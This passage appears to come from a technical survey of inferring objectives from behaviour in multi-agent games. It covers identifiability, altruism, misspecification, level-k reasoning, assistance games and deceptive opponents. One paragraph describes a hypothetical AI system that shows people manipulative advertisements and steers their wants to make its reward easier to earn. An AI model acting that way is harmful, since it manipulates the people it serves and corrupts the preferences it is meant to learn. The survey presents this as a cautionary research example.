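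Liu and Lin then examined how much American Airlines' choice of routes reveals about its response to Southwest. Their data contain 2,204 quarterly observations of 241 routes between large US cities from 2016 to 2019. The state consists of the level of demand and whether each airline served the route in the previous quarter. They divided the observations into six groups by period and distance to find different Southwest policies.

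Southwest was active in 95.4% of the observations, which left little variation to learn from. Of the 48 unknown payoffs in the flexible model, the data determined 42 independent combinations, so some effects of Southwest on American's payoffs were formally identified. But even the best measured of these effects had an interval 52.7 logits wide (a logit is one unit of log-odds). American's observed behaviour spanned only 8.9 logits, roughly the difference between a 1% and a 99% chance of serving a route. Narrowing the interval to that width would take about 35 times as much information.

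The data were also consistent with a model in which American ignores Southwest entirely, but this is weak evidence that it does, because the data were consistent with very large effects too. The true uncertainty is probably greater than the interval suggests. The six groups differed in fuel prices and types of route, so American's payoffs may not have been the same in all of them. Liu and Lin also tried five ways of defining the states and groups, and in three of them the differences in Southwest's behaviour were no larger than sampling noise would produce.

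### When opponents share the same payoffs

When varied data are hard to find, assumptions about the game can reduce the number of unknowns. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so both players' choices give information about the same payoffs. In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study noisy players whose payoffs are a weighted sum of d known features. If the players have m and n actions, their choice probabilities give m + n − 2 linear equations. These probabilities determine the weights uniquely if and only if d of the equations are independent.

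Take the guard and the intruder who each choose one of two doors. Suppose the guard gains w₁ by catching the intruder at the left door, w₂ at the right door and nothing otherwise. Both players have a precision of 1. The guard chooses left 52.2% of the time and the intruder 36.2%, so their log-odds give

0.362w₁ − 0.638w₂ = 0.09

0.522w₁ − 0.478w₂ = 0.57

and hence w₁ ≈ 2 and w₂ ≈ 1. If all four combinations of doors had unknown payoffs, these two equations would not be enough.

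Having as many equations as unknowns is not always enough to determine the weights either. If the two doors are equally valuable, both players choose at random, whether a capture is worth 1 or 100. Both equations then reduce to w₁ = w₂, so we can't infer from the record how much a capture is worth. In such cases, Liao and colleagues' method returns a set of plausible weights instead of a single answer. They extend it to Markov games by estimating the transition probabilities as well.

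Freihaut and Ramponi find that the rewards in a zero-sum game are also identifiable up to a constant if each reward is a sum of separate terms, one for each player's action. This assumption removes most of the averaging problem, but it excludes games like the one with the guard, where the value of choosing the left door depends on where the intruder goes. A sum of separate terms cannot represent that dependence.

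### Telling altruism from self-interest

A player may also care about what happens to the others. In an earlier example, a player who corrected an error might have disliked the error or might have wanted to spare the other player effort. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, show how an analyst can separate such motives by observing the same people with different partners. They assume that agent i in a group of n maximises

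rᵢ(s, aᵢ) + (λᵢ / (n − 1)) Σ rₖ(s, aₖ)

where rᵢ is the agent's own reward and the sum runs over the other agents. The altruism level λᵢ is 0 for a selfish agent, 1 for one who cares as much about the others' average reward as about its own, and negative for one who wants to harm them.

Suppose a chef keeps passing ingredients to a colleague who loves cooking. The chef may want the meal finished or want to please the colleague. If the chef does the same for a colleague who is indifferent to cooking, the wish to please becomes less likely. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that observing each agent in two groups can determine the altruism levels exactly and the agents' own rewards up to a constant. This requires the partners to behave differently enough to pass a rank test. The test resembles the one for two environments because a new partner, like a new environment, changes how an agent's actions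 affect the future.

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested this in a simulated kitchen with three chefs, two of whom worked at a time. All three were either selfish or slightly hostile to their colleagues. The algorithm received 1,000 recordings, either all from one pair or divided among the three possible pairs. They then used the inferred rewards to train an AI partner with various levels of altruism, and compared how well a chef did with this partner and with one that knew the true rewards. In the table, random guessing would produce an error of 1.

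| Error in | One pair | Three pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism levels | 0.076 | 0.008 |
| Chefs' own rewards | 0.225 | 0.016 |
| How well a chef does with the AI partner | 0.330 | 0.025 |

An AI partner that learned from recordings of three pairs of chefs could be helpful, even though none of those chefs were. For comparison, an existing method learned from one pair. When that method's AI partner was meant to be more altruistic, the chef working with it did no better, and sometimes did worse.

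Villin and Dimitrakakis also state that noisy equilibria are unique, which the stag hunt contradicts. The algorithm they used in the kitchen doesn't depend on uniqueness, because it only measures how far each agent's behaviour is from a noisy best response to the others. A more restrictive assumption is that the agents know one another's rewards. People who have just met would change their behaviour as they learned what their partners wanted, and an analyst could mistake this learning for a difference in altruism.

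## What if the players do not behave as the method assumes?

Even with ideal data, an analyst can infer an objective only by assuming a link between what people want and what they do. Real people act out of habit, misjudge one another and sometimes bluff. If the assumed link is wrong, more data can make the analyst more confident in the wrong objective.

### One agent of unknown rationality

Suppose a commuter takes route A every day although route B is open. The commuter may prefer A, or may prefer B and choose badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, separate the two possibilities by describing an agent as a reward R and a planner p. The planner is a rule that turns any reward into a policy, and it contains all the agent's skill and biases. The observer sees only the policy p(R) and must infer both R and p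 from it. The table shows four pairs that explain the commuter's choice equally well.

| What the commuter wants | How the commuter chooses |
|---|---|
| A more than B | Picks the better route |
| B more than A | Picks the worse route |
| Nothing, since every reward is zero | Takes A whatever the rewards are |
| To perform each action for its own sake | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |

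Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every possible reward fits every policy if the planner is chosen to match. Observing the commuter in other cities would not help, because someone who reliably picks the worst option for the opposite reward behaves the same in every environment as someone who reliably picks the best option for the original one. Whatever a helper does for the commuter, some reward that fits the observed behavior makes the helper's loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

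Preferring the simplest explanation does not identify the true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so it cannot be much shorter than the policy. The last two pairs in the table need only the policy and a few extra lines, so they are close to the minimum length. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds only two minus signs, so simplicity cannot distinguish a person's true reward from its opposite either.

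The true explanation is probably longer, because it must specify how biased the person is in each situation. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete planner would have to include such details. The claim that the true explanation is longer is a conjecture, and the proofs require a programming language in which simple operations have short programs. Counting the programs' running time as well as their length does not remove the problem.

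### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People often agree about what others want, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share assumptions that do not come from observation, called normative assumptions. The noisy-choice model makes the normative assumption that better actions are more likely, which rules out the possibility that a commuter reliably picks the worse route. But the model fails when mistakes are systematic. If the commuter takes route A on 19 days out of 20 from habit, the maximum-entropy estimate is that A is better by ln 19, or 2.94, even if route B is slightly better.

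One remedy is to model the bias. Evans and colleagues did this in 2015 for people who give too much weight to immediate rewards, and inferred the bias together with the preferences. Another is to estimate how people plan from tasks with known rewards, such as games played for money, and use that estimate where the rewards are unknown. This works only if people make the same kinds of mistakes in both kinds of task.

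The analyst can also ask the commuter which route they prefer. Suppose A and B are equally likely to be the preferred route, and people name the one they prefer 90% of the time. If the commuter says "B", the probability that B is preferred rises to 90%, however often the commuter takes A out of habit. But the 90% is a further assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that even the order of the questions can change people's answers about their own values.

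Evidence about how someone reaches a decision may also help identify their objective. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have inferred from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have inferred from his confident play that his hand is better. The two rewards are exact opposites. An observer who knew whether she based her estimate on the cards or on Bob's manner could tell which reward she had, provided the observer could identify which parts of her thinking represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner.

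### Which modelling errors are harmless?

Few analysts expect their model of behaviour to be exactly right, so they need to know which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use two standards. Under the stricter one, an error is harmless if every reward the analyst might infer ranks all policies correctly, while the weaker one requires only that each such reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward. The table gives their results for unlimited data and no other restrictions on the reward.

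| Assumed behaviour | Errors that preserve the whole ranking | Errors that preserve the best policies |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly optimal | None; the ranking is uncertain even without errors | None |
| Noisy choice, valuing each action as if all later choices were optimal | A wrong noise level | Any in which the best action is still the likeliest and every action is possible |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong noise level | Some, but with no simple description |

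Suppose A is the best option for a person, B the second best and C the worst, but the person chooses A 60% of the time, B 10% and C 30%. An analyst who assumes noisy choice correctly infers that A is best, but ranks C above B. This mistake has no effect while A is available, but without A the analyst would choose C over B.

Assuming the wrong noise level is harmless when every reward is inferred, because it multiplies them all by the same number, but not when the analyst already knows some of the rewards. In the earlier example of two drivers at a ramp, doubling the assumed precision changed the estimated collision penalty from 10 to 8.8 because the other penalties were fixed.

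Errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities are more serious. Skalse and Abate prove that, under nearly all behaviour models, such errors can change which policies are best. This happens because different rewards can fit the same behaviour even when the model is correct. If the agent that moves between places A and B has a discount factor of 0.9 but the analyst assumes 0.89, the analyst cannot rule out a reward that contains the additions 0.89Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which would cancel at 0.89. At the true factor of 0.9, potentials Φ of 0 for A and 10 for B lower the value of moving to B and staying there by 1. Potentials of 0 and 1,000 fit the record just as well and lower that value by 100.

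Skalse and Abate presumed in 2022 that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct ranking. In 2024 they replaced the yes-or-no standards with a distance between rewards, which is zero when two rewards rank all policies alike. They conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that very mild errors in the behaviour model can lead to very large errors in the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that wrong transition probabilities are a problem for any policy computed from the optimal action values.

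These theorems concern the worst reward that fits, and a method that favors small rewards would not choose potentials of 1,000. Restricting the form of the reward can also help. For example, a wrong discount factor can be harmless if the analyst knows that only one transition carries a reward. But someone who wants to know what a person values needs a reason to believe that the restriction holds.

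### Players who think only a few steps ahead

In a game, the analyst also needs to model what each player expects the others to do. Equilibrium models assume that these expectations are correct. Level-k models assume instead that people stop after a few steps of reasoning. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, a level-2 player responds to level-1 players, and so on.

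At the ramp, the penalties were 10 for both going, 3 for both waiting, 0 for going while the other waits and 1 for waiting while the other goes. Suppose a level-0 driver goes half the time, and higher levels make noisy choices with a precision of 1. A level-1 driver expects an average penalty of 5 for going and 2 for waiting, and so goes only 5% of the time. A level-2 driver expects the other to wait, and goes 92% of the time.

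The level-2 driver dislikes collisions but usually goes because it expects the other car to stop. An analyst who mistook it for a level-1 driver would set the log-odds of going, 2.43, equal to 2 − c/2, where c is the collision penalty. This gives c = −0.86, which wrongly implies that the driver likes collisions.

Tian, Sun and Tomizuka (2021) therefore infer the drivers' levels and rewards together. Their method keeps a probability for each level and updates it as the driver acts. If levels 1 and 2 are equally likely beforehand, seeing this driver go once raises the probability of level 2 to 95%. The method then adjusts the reward to make the recorded actions more likely, averaging over the levels. In tests on recorded human driving, the inferred rewards explained drivers' behaviour better than rewards inferred by two other methods.

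This supports allowing for differences between drivers, but it is weaker evidence that drivers reason in levels, because a flexible model can also fit other kinds of differences. The results also depend on the level-0 rule. If level-0 drivers always gave way, level-1 drivers would usually go and level-2 drivers would usually wait. When the rewards are known, only the level has to be inferred, and Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2023) describe earlier work by Yoshida and colleagues on that case in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*.

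### Players who are still learning

Advertisers who bid for space beside search results often adjust their bids, and many of these bids are experiments. An analyst who treats each one as an equilibrium choice will therefore misjudge what a click is worth to the advertiser. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) assume only that the advertiser has low regret, meaning that over the whole period it did nearly as well as the best fixed bid would have done. Many learning algorithms guarantee low regret in the long run, even if the players never reach an equilibrium.

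Let v be the value of a click and ε the total regret that the analyst allows. For every alternative bid b′,

v × (extra clicks from b′) ≤ (extra cost of b′) + ε

Suppose an advertiser won 100 clicks for $100 in a week. A higher fixed bid would have won 150 clicks for $250, and a lower one 60 clicks for $40. Let v be the value of a click to the advertiser. If the advertiser has no regret, the higher bid implies 50v ≤ 150 and the lower one implies 40v ≥ 60, so v is between $1.50 and $3. If the analyst allows a regret of $20, the range widens to between $1 and $3.40.

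The result is a set of pairs (v, ε), each a possible value and the regret it would imply. Because every condition is linear, the set is convex and easy to compute. An analyst who needs a single number can take the value that implies the least regret. Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to data from Microsoft's search-advertising auctions. The calculation keeps competitors' bids as recorded, so it ignores how the competitors would have reacted to a different bid.

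### Recent methods for imperfect equilibria

Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, use the same quantity as Goktas and colleagues but compute it separately for each observation. Their loss adds up the most each player could have gained by acting differently while the others acted as recorded. They show that this loss is convex if the payoffs are linear in the unknown parameters, and that it tolerates noisy data better than methods based on first-order conditions.

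The machine operator with the faulty sensor shows why. From recorded corrections of −1 and −3, the residual method estimated the weight on error as 0.6 instead of 1. The method uses only the slope of the cost at the recorded action, and making the whole cost flatter reduces that slope. The possible gain also depends on the curvature, since a player on a flatter slope must move further to reach the best action. Minimising the total gain gives a weight of 0.79, which is still too low but closer to 1.

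Feik and colleagues also relate the loss to prediction error, the squared distance from the recorded actions to the nearest equilibrium of the inferred game:

(μ − L/2) × prediction error ≤ loss

Here L bounds the curvature of each player's payoff in its own action, and μ measures how strongly the players' incentives jointly push them towards equilibrium. A small loss guarantees good predictions only if μ exceeds L/2. This condition is demanding, and the two operators with weights of 1 and 2 fail it, since μ is 1.84 and L is 6. If each payoff is linear in the player's own action, there is no curvature to use, and the loss equals the older loss based on first-order conditions.

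They tested the method on 50 simulated games in which 20 firms chose how much to sell in seven markets. With 20 observations per game, both methods predicted new equilibria almost perfectly when noise was low. Once the noise exceeded about 5% of the size of the recorded actions, the older method's error rose sharply, while the new method's rose slowly. When the data were very noisy, extra observations made the older method's predictions worse and improved the new method's. The simulated firms played exact equilibria before the researchers added random noise, so the test did not include firms that make systematic mistakes or are still learning.

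Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026), in *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games*, compare two assumptions about how two players behave when each has two actions. One method assumes a correlated equilibrium, in which players may follow a shared signal. When the game has two equilibria in which neither player chooses at random, as at the ramp, every correlated equilibrium is a mixture of five extreme ones with known formulas. The method finds the mixture and the payoffs that make the records most likely.

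Their other method assumes that both players move at the same time, each responding noisily to the other's last action. The resulting long-run behaviour is always unique, unlike a quantal response equilibrium, but it can be odd. At the ramp, with a precision of 1, two such drivers would both go 24% of the time, because after both give way, each expects the other to give way again and so goes. The figure was 0.006% when the drivers took turns to respond.

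Aguirre Salazar and colleagues tested the methods in a traffic simulator, where two cars approached an intersection without traffic lights. When a signal privately told each driver what to do, the correlated-equilibrium method predicted 86.4% of actions correctly, against 41.8% for an older method that also assumes correlated equilibrium. When the drivers had no signal, the noisy-response method predicted 72.6% correctly. The researchers gave no accuracy figure for the correlated-equilibrium method without the signal, so the experiment does not show how much the better assumption helped.

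Assuming the right equilibrium concept did not guarantee better estimates either. In another test, the data came from a correlated equilibrium, but the noisy-response method estimated the payoffs better than the older correlated-equilibrium method. With 2,000 observations, the average error was 0.043 for the noisy-response method, 0.111 for the older correlated-equilibrium method and 0.017 for the new correlated-equilibrium method.

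### People who act in order to teach

Someone who knows that a robot is learning from them may change what they do. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues (2016) modelled this as a game, now usually called an assistance game. The person and the robot both try to maximize the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot learns about the reward from the person's actions, and the person takes this into account when choosing how to act.

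In their example, a person values paperclips at θ each and staples at 1 − θ each, and θ could be anything from 0 to 1. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would infer only that θ is below a half and make 90 staples, for a total value of 46.92. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot can infer that the person values the two about equally and make 50 of each, for a total value of 51.

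The best demonstration therefore differs from the action that would be best by itself. At θ = 0.45, for example, the person does best by making one of each, even though staples are worth 22% more to them than paperclips. An analyst who assumed that the person was only maximising the value of the first two items would wrongly infer that they valued paperclips and staples equally.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that finding the best joint behaviour reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker, in which the state includes the robot's beliefs about θ. In simulated navigation tasks, robots did better when they learned from teaching demonstrations than from ordinary expert demonstrations. The approach relies on the human and the robot understanding each other's strategies and wanting the same thing.

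A robot that takes part can also alter the behaviour from which it learns. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then infers from their purchases that they like the products. If the system assigns even a small probability to altered behaviour revealing true preferences, it may get a higher expected reward by steering people towards wants that are easy to satisfy.

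### Inferring objectives while playing

Drivers do not share one objective, and a car in traffic cannot finish learning before it has to act. Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora (2022), in *Learning to Play Trajectory Games Against Opponents with Unknown Objectives*, describe a robot that repeats four steps:

1. Record the other players' movements over the last ten time steps.
2. Adjust the estimates of their objectives so that the equilibrium fits these movements better.
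3. Solve the game for the coming ten steps using the new estimates.
4. Carry out only the first planned action, then start again.

The second step follows the gradient of the likelihood, which requires knowing how the equilibrium changes with the objectives. Liu and colleagues' method also works when players have limits, such as lane boundaries or a minimum distance. A player at a limit stays there when the objectives change slightly, so the calculation holds that part of the solution fixed and differentiates the rest.

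The method was tested in simulations of a car merging onto a busy road, without being given the other drivers' preferred lanes and speeds. The table shows the number of collisions in 100 trials.

| How the merging car predicts the others | 3 cars | 5 cars | 7 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infers objectives, taking limits into account | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Infers objectives with Peters and colleagues' method, without limits | 0 | 1 | 7 |
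| Assumes that drivers prefer their initial lane and speed | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Assumes constant velocity | 28 | 44 | 43 |

With seven cars, each update took 0.68 seconds on average, too slow for a car that needed a new plan every 0.1 seconds. Using a neural network to supply the first guess reduced the time by more than 60% with little loss in performance. On a real wheeled robot that followed another robot or a person, updates took 0.035 seconds. The simulated drivers played an equilibrium of the same kind of game that the merging car assumed, and none had a reason to hide what they wanted.

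### Probing for information

A participant can also choose actions that make the others reveal more about their objectives. In *Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games* (Ward, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a leader moves first and has a short list of hypotheses about the follower's objective. The leader plans a trajectory that would make the follower's behavior differ as much as possible between hypotheses.

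Suppose a driving assistant recommends a speed, and drivers average 85% of it (slow), 100% (obedient) or 115% (fast), with random variation of about 5 km/h. Suppose also that a driver is initially equally likely to be slow or obedient. If the assistant recommends 20 km/h, a slow driver averages 17 km/h, and observing that speed makes "slow" only 1.2 times as likely as "obedient". If it recommends 60 km/h, a slow driver averages 51 km/h, and observing that speed makes "slow" five times as likely as "obedient".

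Ward and colleagues measure the difference between two hypotheses by the squared distance between their predicted trajectories, relative to the trajectories' random variation. The leader then maximises the smallest difference between any pair, so that no two hypotheses remain hard to tell apart. This optimisation problem is not convex, but a standard method finds good local solutions.

In one simulation, a follower pursued one of three vehicles and the leader had to work out which. The optimised plan sent the vehicles in different directions, and the leader's error was orders of magnitude smaller than with random trajectories. In a second simulation, with a driving assistant, the advantage was significant only after the first six seconds, partly because the road limited what the assistant could recommend. In both simulations, the leader planned only to gain information and keep its controls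 smooth. A real driving assistant would also have to consider whether an informative speed was safe.

### Opponents who have a reason to mislead

Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores deception. Suppose a robot car infers a driver's collision penalty, which is actually 10, from one encounter at the ramp and then meets the same driver 20 more times. If the driver gives way in that first encounter, the robot learns that it can go ahead every time, and the driver's penalties add up to 21. If the driver goes ahead instead, the worst result is one collision penalty of 10, after which the robot always gives way and the driver incurs no further penalty.

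A passive method that treats the first encounter as a complete game would infer that the driver preferred a collision to waiting, so that the penalty was at most 1. Recording more bluffs would only strengthen this conclusion. The driver is choosing the best action in a longer game, in which the robot's beliefs affect the outcome, rather than deviating at random from the best action.

Including the later encounters in the model corrects the error but may leave the robot with little information. If cautious and reckless drivers both have a reason to go, seeing a driver go does not help the robot tell them apart. Behaviour is more informative when an agent would lose more than it gained by misleading the observer. With only five later encounters, the driver would lose 6 in total by giving way, less than the 10 lost in a collision. If the driver expected the robot to go ahead the first time,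 bluffing would not be worthwhile, so a driver who went anyway would probably be reckless.
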